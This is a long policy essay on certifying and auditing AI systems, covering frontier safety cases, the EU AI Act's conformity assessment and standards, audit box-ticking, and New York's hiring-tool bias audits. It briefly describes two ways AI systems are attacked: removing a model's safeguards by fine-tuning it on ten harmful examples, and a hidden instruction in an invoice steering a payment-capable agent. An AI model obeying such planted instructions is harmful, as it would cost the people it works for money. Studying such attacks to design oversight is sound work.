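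*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several remedies in OpenAI's September guidelines. The leader of the training run is accountable for the safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the case's contents.

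These measures should catch some careless reasoning, but the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. Under ISO/IEC definitions, a safety case that only the developer approves is a first-party assessment, however critical the internal reviewers are.

Outside reviewers may not be enough either. One proposal, which has some support in the AI industry, would require a developer to halt if third-party auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and could end up approving dangerous work. They might also treat some companies more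 leniently than others.

Developers make these decisions anyway, and without a written case outsiders would have even less to examine. But Westover's objection is strong against using safety cases as certificates, because reviewers of frontier models lack the shared background that lets engineers agree on whether an air tank is safe. Until reviewers agree on how to decide whether a model is safe, an approved safety case is better understood as a record of the developer's reasoning.

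### Expiry dates and unscheduled changes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. At least once a year, auditors check a sample of the management system in a *surveillance audit*, and they do a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended. AIUC-1's testers return every quarter, and Sensiba reports that AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. For developers' internal safeguards, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with published reports at least quarterly.

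Frequent testing helps, but tests are scheduled by date, regardless of how often the software changes. A company that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions a quarter. If testers examine one of them, customers spend most of the quarter using versions that nobody has tested against the standard. With yearly tests, testers would examine one version in 52.

A model update at least has a date and a version number, but a company can also change an agent without changing the model inside it. For example, the company could give an agent that reads invoices a tool to pay them. A hidden instruction in an invoice could then cost the company money, where before it could only cause a wrong summary.

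Customers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. The model is now obsolete, but the experiment shows why a test result for a base model can't be assumed to hold for a customer's version.

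*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes identifying the tested model by filing a *hash* with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a developer swaps in a different model, the code won't match. But even a slight change to one weight produces a different hash, while adding the payment tool leaves it the same. The hash therefore proves which file the auditor tested, but somebody still has to decide which changes matter.

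Evidence can also become outdated when people start using a system differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff using a model on long tasks had found failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Its September guidelines apply the same approach to training. If a newly discovered flaw could invalidate a safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect, regardless of when the next review is due.

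### When a changed system becomes a new one

The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new, and requires a new conformity assessment, after a *substantial modification*. This means a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

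Because planned changes don't count, a provider has a reason to describe its plans broadly. A bank's supplier might write that it will retrain the loan model every month on new applications and release the result only if accuracy stays above 85%. An assessor can evaluate that plan and later check whether the supplier followed it. A plan to "improve the model as needed" would cover almost any change. Ferrario doubts that providers can anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI, whose intended purpose is often vague.

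Ferrario proposes a more explicit test, drawn from philosophers' work on what makes an artefact the same object over time. A system remains the same if its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and how well it meets them overall all stay the same. In the hospital case described earlier, the new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation changed the requirements, so by this test the system became a different one unless the provider had planned for these changes.

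Read strictly, the third condition would make a system a different one after any small change in performance. Ferrario therefore suggests dividing performance into a few broad levels and considering reassessment only when a system moves from one level to another. If accuracy of 90% or more counts as high, a fall from 90.5% to 89.5% would trigger a review, but a fall from 97% to 91% would not. Any threshold has this effect, but the provider and the assessor can at least agree on the threshold in advance.

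They also have to agree on which version to compare each update with. If a model loses 0.2 percentage points in each nightly update, no single update looks important, but after 30 nights it has lost 6 points. Comparing each version with the one the assessor examined, rather than with the previous night's, would reveal the decline.

Ferrario wants the levels to combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities, so that a temporary decline in one is tolerable if the others remain high. This would prevent needless reassessments, but it has the same problem as the bank's transparency grade. Unless fairness had its own minimum, a system could become much less fair to older patients and keep its certificate because it had become more accurate for everyone else.

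The same question arises between copies of a system. The provider in Ferrario's example sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and engineers at one of them, the hospital, changed its copy. If an authority finds a dangerous fault there, it has to decide whether the other eleven institutions must stop using their copies. For high-risk systems that aren't part of an already regulated product, the AI Act has no rule for when two copies count as the same system.

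## How the EU AI Act assesses high-risk systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, is the largest attempt so far to make AI principles certifiable. It follows the pattern of EU product safety law, with essential requirements, harmonised standards, notified bodies and a CE marking. A company that sells software that ranks job applicants will have to follow much the same steps as a company that sells air tanks.

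The Act requires a conformity assessment only for *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because they are safety components of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or are such a product themselves. This applies only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

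The provider of a listed system can decide that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, but needs no conformity assessment. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the hiring and loan systems described earlier would both be high-risk.

### What became of the seven requirements

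The Act's preamble refers to the seven requirements that the High-Level Expert Group published in 2019. Legislators gave most of them some binding form:

| 2019 requirement | Closest binding rule for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
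| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data, alongside existing privacy law |
| Transparency | Article 13: instructions for the organisations that use the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: examining the data for bias and reducing it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, only voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17: documentation, logs and a quality management system |

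Fairness changed the most. No article requires a system to be fair or specifies a metric such as the selection-rate ratio. Providers have to look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps against them. An assessor can check whether the hiring vendor did this, but the Act doesn't specify how large a gap between men and women may remain.

### Human oversight, from guideline to standard

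In 2019 the expert group described three kinds of human oversight, in which a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system while it runs, or decide whether and when to use it. The group left developers to work out which kind suited their system, and added that a system with less human oversight needs more testing and stricter governance.

Article 14 is more specific. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

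- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Human oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The Act is more exact about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An assessor can easily check for two confirmations, but has no comparable way to decide whether a recruiter using an AI system is sufficiently aware of automation bias.

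A harmonised standard is supposed to fill this gap. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards supporting the Act, including one on human oversight. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which put oversight in the same draft as logging and transparency (prEN 18229-1).

Suppose a vendor asks 20 recruiters to review 50 ranked applications each. The vendor plants five obvious mistakes in each batch, 100 in total, and the recruiters correct 60 of them. When they review similar applications without the software's ranking, they catch 80, so the ranking has apparently made them less careful. Such a standard could require recruiters to catch at least 90 of the 100 mistakes, or at least as many as they would without the software. An assessor could check either requirement, but someone has to choose between them, and the choice affects how many applicants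 the system wrongly rejects.

The test also leaves out the conditions in which people use the system. The vendor can design a good override button, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or thirty seconds for each application. The Act requires employers to assign competent people to oversight, a duty that the vendor's conformity assessment does not cover.

### Who carries out the assessment

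Article 43 determines the procedure:

| System | Procedure | Is there a notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exams | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
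| Regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the Act's requirements, then verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the sale, though national authorities can demand it later. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

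So the loan system with the unreadable printout and the hiring system with the disputed ratio could both carry a CE marking without any outside assessment. According to the preamble, legislators wanted to limit outside assessment at first because professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, and these systems pose different risks. A notified body that doesn't know how to judge a hiring system would add cost and false reassurance. But providers under internal control have even less reason to be strict with themselves, and outside assessors won't gain experience with hiring systems if providers aren't required to use them.

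Annex VII is much more demanding. A notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can get access to the training and test data, and if the provider's tests are unconvincing, it can run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, during which the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI doesn't require any such outside surveillance.

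For biometrics, publishing more standards can mean less outside scrutiny. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, the maker of a face recognition system has to go to a notified body. Once they exist and the maker applies them in full, it can assess the system itself. The rationale is that an agreed text leaves a provider less room to be lenient, which is plausible if the text contains definite criteria. If the standard on oversight only told providers to take "appropriate" measures, the maker could assess its own system with little guidance and no outside check.

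The Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics, and this includes the art installation that reads visitors' emotions. The installation's team assessed the system themselves. But a company selling a similar system once the rules apply would need a notified body to assess it if the standards still weren't ready.

### Why the rules start later than planned

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

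Legislators cited delays to the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Companies would have had to comply with general requirements without knowing what would count as meeting them, at a cost legislators considered unjustified. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was also late. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the guidance would miss its deadline of 2 February 2026, the second such miss, and that several countries had yet to choose their enforcement bodies.

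The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the requirements will apply even if a standard is missing. Companies therefore know when the rules start, and the standards bodies are under pressure to finish, but a provider might have to interpret Article 14 on its own.

The delay matters more because of an exemption for systems already on the market. Suppose the hiring vendor sells its first copy in November 2027. It can keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without a conformity assessment unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption makes sense for a lift, whose manufacturer can't easily redesign units already in production, but it gives software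 vendors a reason to release early and then describe later changes as insignificant.

### The first harmonised standard

The committee finished its quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, before the one on human oversight. EN 18286 sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise its work to comply with Article 17. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted it, and the public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* catalogue entry. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026.

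EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as applicable from 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish engineering news report from Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the publication to 19 October.

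Article 17 requires more than ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that several AI companies are already certified to. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, compared the two and found that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the Act's requirements for a legal compliance strategy, serious incident reporting, and communication with authorities and notified bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 covers data management only through controls that a company can leave out. BSI therefore sees EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement.

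CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says that the standard "changes everything". A hiring vendor that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, but not for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself. The vendor might have an excellent procedure for reviewing human oversight and still sell software that recruiters follow blindly.

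For the same reason, EN 18286 doesn't let makers of biometric systems avoid notified bodies. To do so, the makers would need standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system. CEN and CENELEC present EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging to follow.

CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the work. Small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote, though EN 18286 did go through one. They promised in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the results would still be comprehensive and inclusive.

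### Finding enough notified bodies

A country that designates a notified body has to specify which systems the body is competent to assess. The Act had no common categories for this until the 2026 regulation added Annex XIV, a list of codes. Some codes identify the product law that applies, others one of three kinds of biometric system, and others the technology. To assess a webcam system that detects emotions, a body would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the code for machine learning on images and video.

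The codes make it harder for a body that knows medical devices to claim expertise in everything that contains AI. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". An authority that grants this code has to judge whether the applicant can assess AI agents, although assessors have not yet agreed on how to assess them.

Accreditors have made more progress on the general requirements. According to Jacobs and colleagues, neither the EU nor any member state had set a standard for bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. European co-operation for Accreditation recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because Annex VII involves examining technical documentation as well as auditing the organisation. A body accredited only to audit management systems would lack the technical competence for this work.

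Because new designations take time, legislators let existing notified bodies assess the AI in products they already cover, provided their designation included checks of their independence and their competence in AI. A body that assesses lifts, for example, may also assess the AI in them. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only the application deadline. That deadline falls about six months before the requirements for products begin to apply, so the arrangement mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. Where a product law allows it, bodies can also use a single application and assessment for both that law and the AI Act.

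The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for assessing it before sale. The Commission delegates this work to notified bodies and can immediately withdraw it from one that does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

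The AI Office's assessments cover mainly biometric systems, too narrow a group to amount to a licensing system for powerful AI. Its authority over systems built on a company's own model excludes those related to regulated products, and most other high-risk systems go through internal control. If a company built a face identification service on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would assess it, but the company would assess a hiring assistant built on the same model internally.

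### Examining the product or the organisation

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, found a different problem with regulated products when they compared the procedures in each product law with the Act's own Annex VII. Many product laws let manufacturers choose procedures that examine the product but not the organisation behind it. A notified body might examine a specimen of the design and leave the manufacturer to control production, as it does for a small air tank.

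They argue that this is inadequate for AI. An assessor often can't predict how a complex model will behave, and a model that keeps learning may become worse or more biased after the examination. It therefore matters whether the manufacturer has a working system for noticing and responding to such changes. For these products, the original Act added checks of the AI's technical documentation, and tests if needed, but no audit of the quality management system.

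In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding the audit, but its proposal also deleted the sentence that required checks of the AI itself. Some product laws allow a procedure based entirely on the manufacturer's quality system (Module H). Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under the proposal, a notified body could have approved a product assessed this way after looking only at the organisation.

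They wrote before legislators had settled the final text, which avoids both problems:

| Version of Article 43(3) | Audit of the organisation | Examination of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Only if the product's own law requires it | Yes |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | Yes | Only if the product's own law requires it |
| Adopted regulation, 2026 | Yes, with continuing surveillance | Yes |

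The paper's other criticisms still apply. A product's AI is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws were written without AI in mind. Most custom-made medical devices, even those in the highest risk class, are exempt from outside assessment unless they are implants. The AI Act's product rules therefore wouldn't treat diagnostic software commissioned by a hospital as high-risk, even if a wrong answer could be fatal. Jacobs and colleagues thought legislators probably hadn't intended this and called for an urgent correction, but the 2026 regulation didn't make one.

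The regulation did clarify whether AI can be high-risk in a product whose manufacturer can avoid a notified body. Some laws, such as the one on toys, allow this if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. On a literal reading of the Act, the AI in those toys would never be high-risk, because an outside assessment is never strictly required. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading, and the new wording supports them because it implies that a high-risk product can have this option. The manufacturer may use the option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. But the new text doesn't specify who would audit the quality system if no notified body is involved.

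Legislators removed machinery from most of the AI Act because manufacturers had complained about overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It can also relax the AI Act's requirements for other products where the laws covering those products give at least the same protection.

### Should standards committees decide questions about rights?

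Whoever sets the pass mark for the recruiters' test decides how many applicants may lose a job because nobody noticed the software's mistake. Many legal scholars object to leaving such decisions to private standards bodies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where the European Parliament has no vote and the people affected have little influence. They also noted that CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights.

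Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the standards committee, JTC 21, came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't prove that they wrote weak standards, and companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. It is still a concern because a vendor can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few organisations representing job applicants could afford.

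CEN and CENELEC reply that their process is open to other interests. For example, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Participation offers some protection, although consumer groups have far fewer participants than industry does.

The European Commission's *Standardisation of the AI Act* argues that harmonised standards will provide legal certainty and support innovation. The Commission also has some control over the standards. Its request required CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and bring in expertise on fundamental rights, and it has to assess each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Providers don't have to follow the standards, and the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies fail.

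The Commission's review guards against a standard that omits something the law requires, but it offers less protection where the law leaves the answer open. If the committee decided that catching 60 out of 100 planted mistakes was enough, the reviewer would have no number in Article 14 to compare it with. Providers are free to ignore the standards, but that doesn't help the applicants either, since they have no say in whether a vendor follows one.

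On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Anjinho can investigate poor administration and make recommendations, but she can't overturn a standard. More transparency would at least let outsiders see who argued for a limit and why.

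EN 18286 largely avoids this dispute because it covers a company's procedures. People who disagree about fair hiring can still agree that a vendor should report serious incidents. The standard on human oversight will be harder to write. JTC 21 could stay out of the moral argument by leaving out a pass mark and requiring each provider to set and justify its own. The hiring vendor would then choose the limit, run the test and sign the declaration.

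## Whether certification changes conduct or only paperwork

Requiring a hiring vendor to set a limit, run a test and sign a declaration might improve its system, or might only add paperwork. Researchers have found both results in other industries. New York City has also been trying out mandatory audits of hiring software since 2023.

### How box-ticking happens

Box-ticking means meeting the letter of the criteria without serving their purpose, and a company doesn't have to be dishonest to do it. Suppose a scheme requires the vendor to review its system for bias every month, and the auditor checks this by asking for twelve signed forms. A real review takes a data scientist two days, while filling in the form takes five minutes. The auditor sees the same forms either way, so a manager who skips the reviews saves 24 days of work a year and still gets the certificate.

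Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the wider pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they check the organisation's own controls, and organisations respond by building controls that are easy to audit. Some organisations keep the audit away from their real work by leaving it to a compliance department. In others the audit changes the work, because staff concentrate on whatever the auditors can count. When a scandal happens despite the audits, the usual response is to demand more of them.

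In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the sociologists Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two failures that people often confuse. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, as when the manager signs forms for reviews that never happened. In *means–ends decoupling*, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule doesn't achieve its goal. For example, the vendor might carry out all twelve reviews but compare only men with women, when the system's fault is that it rejects older applicants.

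A surprise visit could expose the fake reviews, but it wouldn't help the older applicants, because the vendor already does everything the scheme requires. Stricter enforcement therefore fixes only policy–practice decoupling, and fixing the other kind requires rewriting the criteria.

*AI Certification* applies this distinction to AI, treating "ethics washing", in which a company advertises principles it doesn't act on, as a case of the first failure. A scheme could cause the second failure by requiring a particular dataset because it is diverse, which would leave certified companies worse off once better datasets appeared. The paper also explains that AI is hard for outsiders to check because they can discover that a system is biased only by observing many of its decisions, and they can't discover how thoroughly the developer tested it without inside information.

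### Seals for untrustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a certifier of online privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, wanted to know whether visitors could learn anything from the seal. The seal should raise their trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used data from the company SiteAdvisor to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

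In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a summary of results from more than 500,000 popular sites, Edelman reported that 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

A seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so if the requirements are easy to meet, the least trustworthy sites have the strongest reason to apply. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Edelman suggested that such a seal can survive for years because some users learn slowly. The first sites to join are reputable and give the seal a good name, which later sites exploit.

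TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, since a site can rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and an address entered there received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe's rules allowed heavy emailing, so part of the problem was means–ends decoupling. SiteAdvisor tested for behaviour that users disliked, which TRUSTe hadn't always prohibited.

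TRUSTe also enforced its rules weakly, relying mainly on complaints and on what sites said about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a positive but limited sign of trustworthiness.

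### Factory audits before two disasters

Clothing brands that buy from factories abroad often rely on *social audits*, which check working conditions against a code. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi to SA8000, a standard that requires a safe workplace and also covers matters such as child labour. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court eventually found that arsonists had started it, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped the workers. The factory therefore held a certificate even though it wasn't meeting the standard's safety requirement. RINA denied responsibility.

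The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. In the previous two years, auditors had assessed garment factories inside it against codes on working conditions. The auditors weren't structural engineers. The codes didn't require them to check whether the columns could support the upper floors, some of which the owner had added illegally, so even an auditor who enforced every clause could have missed the danger.

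These cases became famous because so many people died, so we can't use them to estimate how often social audits fail. They do show that an auditor's visit isn't enough if the auditor misses a locked door or isn't told to check the columns.

After the Rana Plaza collapse, more than 200 brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions that worked quite differently from an ordinary social audit. It sent engineers to inspect the factories, published their reports, and required brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the faults found in the first inspections. That figure is self-reported, but it counts repairs to sprinklers, doors and columns rather than the adoption of policies.

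### Fewer injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence that certification can improve conduct concerns OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for workplace health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required procedures but set no limit on bad results, so a factory could in principle have kept its certificate despite many injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Careful employers may be more likely to apply for certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have been misleading. The researchers therefore tested separately whether workplaces that later became certified already had fewer injuries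 than similar ones, and whether their injuries fell further after certification, relative to workplaces that stayed uncertified.

Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification was followed by a further fall of about 20% in injuries and illnesses. Suppose similar uncertified plants each have 10 injuries a year and a plant that is about to apply has 8. If its injuries fall by 20% after certification, to 6.4, while the others stay at 10, the gap grows from 2 injuries to 3.6, so only 1.6 of the final gap comes from the change after certification.

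This design accounts for lasting differences between employers better than for changes that coincide with certification. A new plant manager might apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and the certificate would get credit for the effect of the new machines. Employers also record their own injuries. Still, the certificate attracted better applicants and they improved afterwards, which is the opposite of Edelman's result.

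In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 US listed manufacturers that held the certificate. Their safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved more than the researchers would have expected without it. The gains were larger at companies with more complex and tightly connected operations, where one mistake can quickly affect everything else.

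BSI, which sells such certificates, also cites the injury research as evidence for the newer ISO 45001, although the researchers examined only OHSAS 18001. The evidence for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is similar but weaker. According to *AI Certification*, studies found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies with those practices improved their environmental performance. On this evidence, a certificate for procedures can avoid both kinds of decoupling.

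### What New York's bias audits compute

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021, and according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers *automated employment decision tools*, which score, rank or select people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

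If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio described earlier, comparing each group with the one selected most often. The city's rules call this the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference at the top of the ranking, as in this invented example:

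| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Among the 20 highest scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

If the employer interviews only the top 20, men are three times as likely as women to get an interview, but the published ratio is a perfect 1, even though the auditor followed the rules exactly.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The auditor reports a number but doesn't decide whether it is good enough, as certification would require. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 is as compliant as one with 0.9, provided the employer publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply. Lawmakers also hoped that public figures would put pressure on employers, since applicants could avoid companies with bad results and federal officials could investigate those companies.

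The rules also leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors must work out for themselves how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

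Suppose two banks score job applicants with the same tool. The first weights the score at 40% and the interview and work experience at 30% each. The second weights the score at 30% and the interview at 40%. If neither uses the score to overrule people, only the first bank needs an audit. Someone who applied to both would face the same algorithm with different legal protection, and couldn't tell why.

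*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report.

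Nobody could tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one but have decided that the law didn't apply. It might also have hidden the report deep in its website, or ignored the law. The researchers called this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can't tell from a missing report whether the employer broke the law.

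They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that company's conduct but may not have made its hiring fairer.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, missed that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students started their search, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

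The law gives employers an incentive to publish good results and hide bad ones, much as TRUSTe's lax rules attracted untrustworthy websites. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### Random numbers and missing applicants

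Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, even though almost all of those companies use software to track applicants. (Some of that software wouldn't count as a decision tool under the law.)

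In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That looks much worse than nine out of 386, partly because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it among the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

Many audits had too little data to settle the matter. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for well over half. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. Suppose a tool selected half of the men and 40 of 100 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.8, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 90 out of 150, which is higher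 than the rate for men.

Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share would be 28%. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme case is unlikely, but even at 28%, an outsider can't rely on many of the reassuring results.

Other problems came from what the law allows. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. In at least one case the auditor produced fake scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough of them any tool would look fair. Employers can also share an audit based on data pooled from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report.

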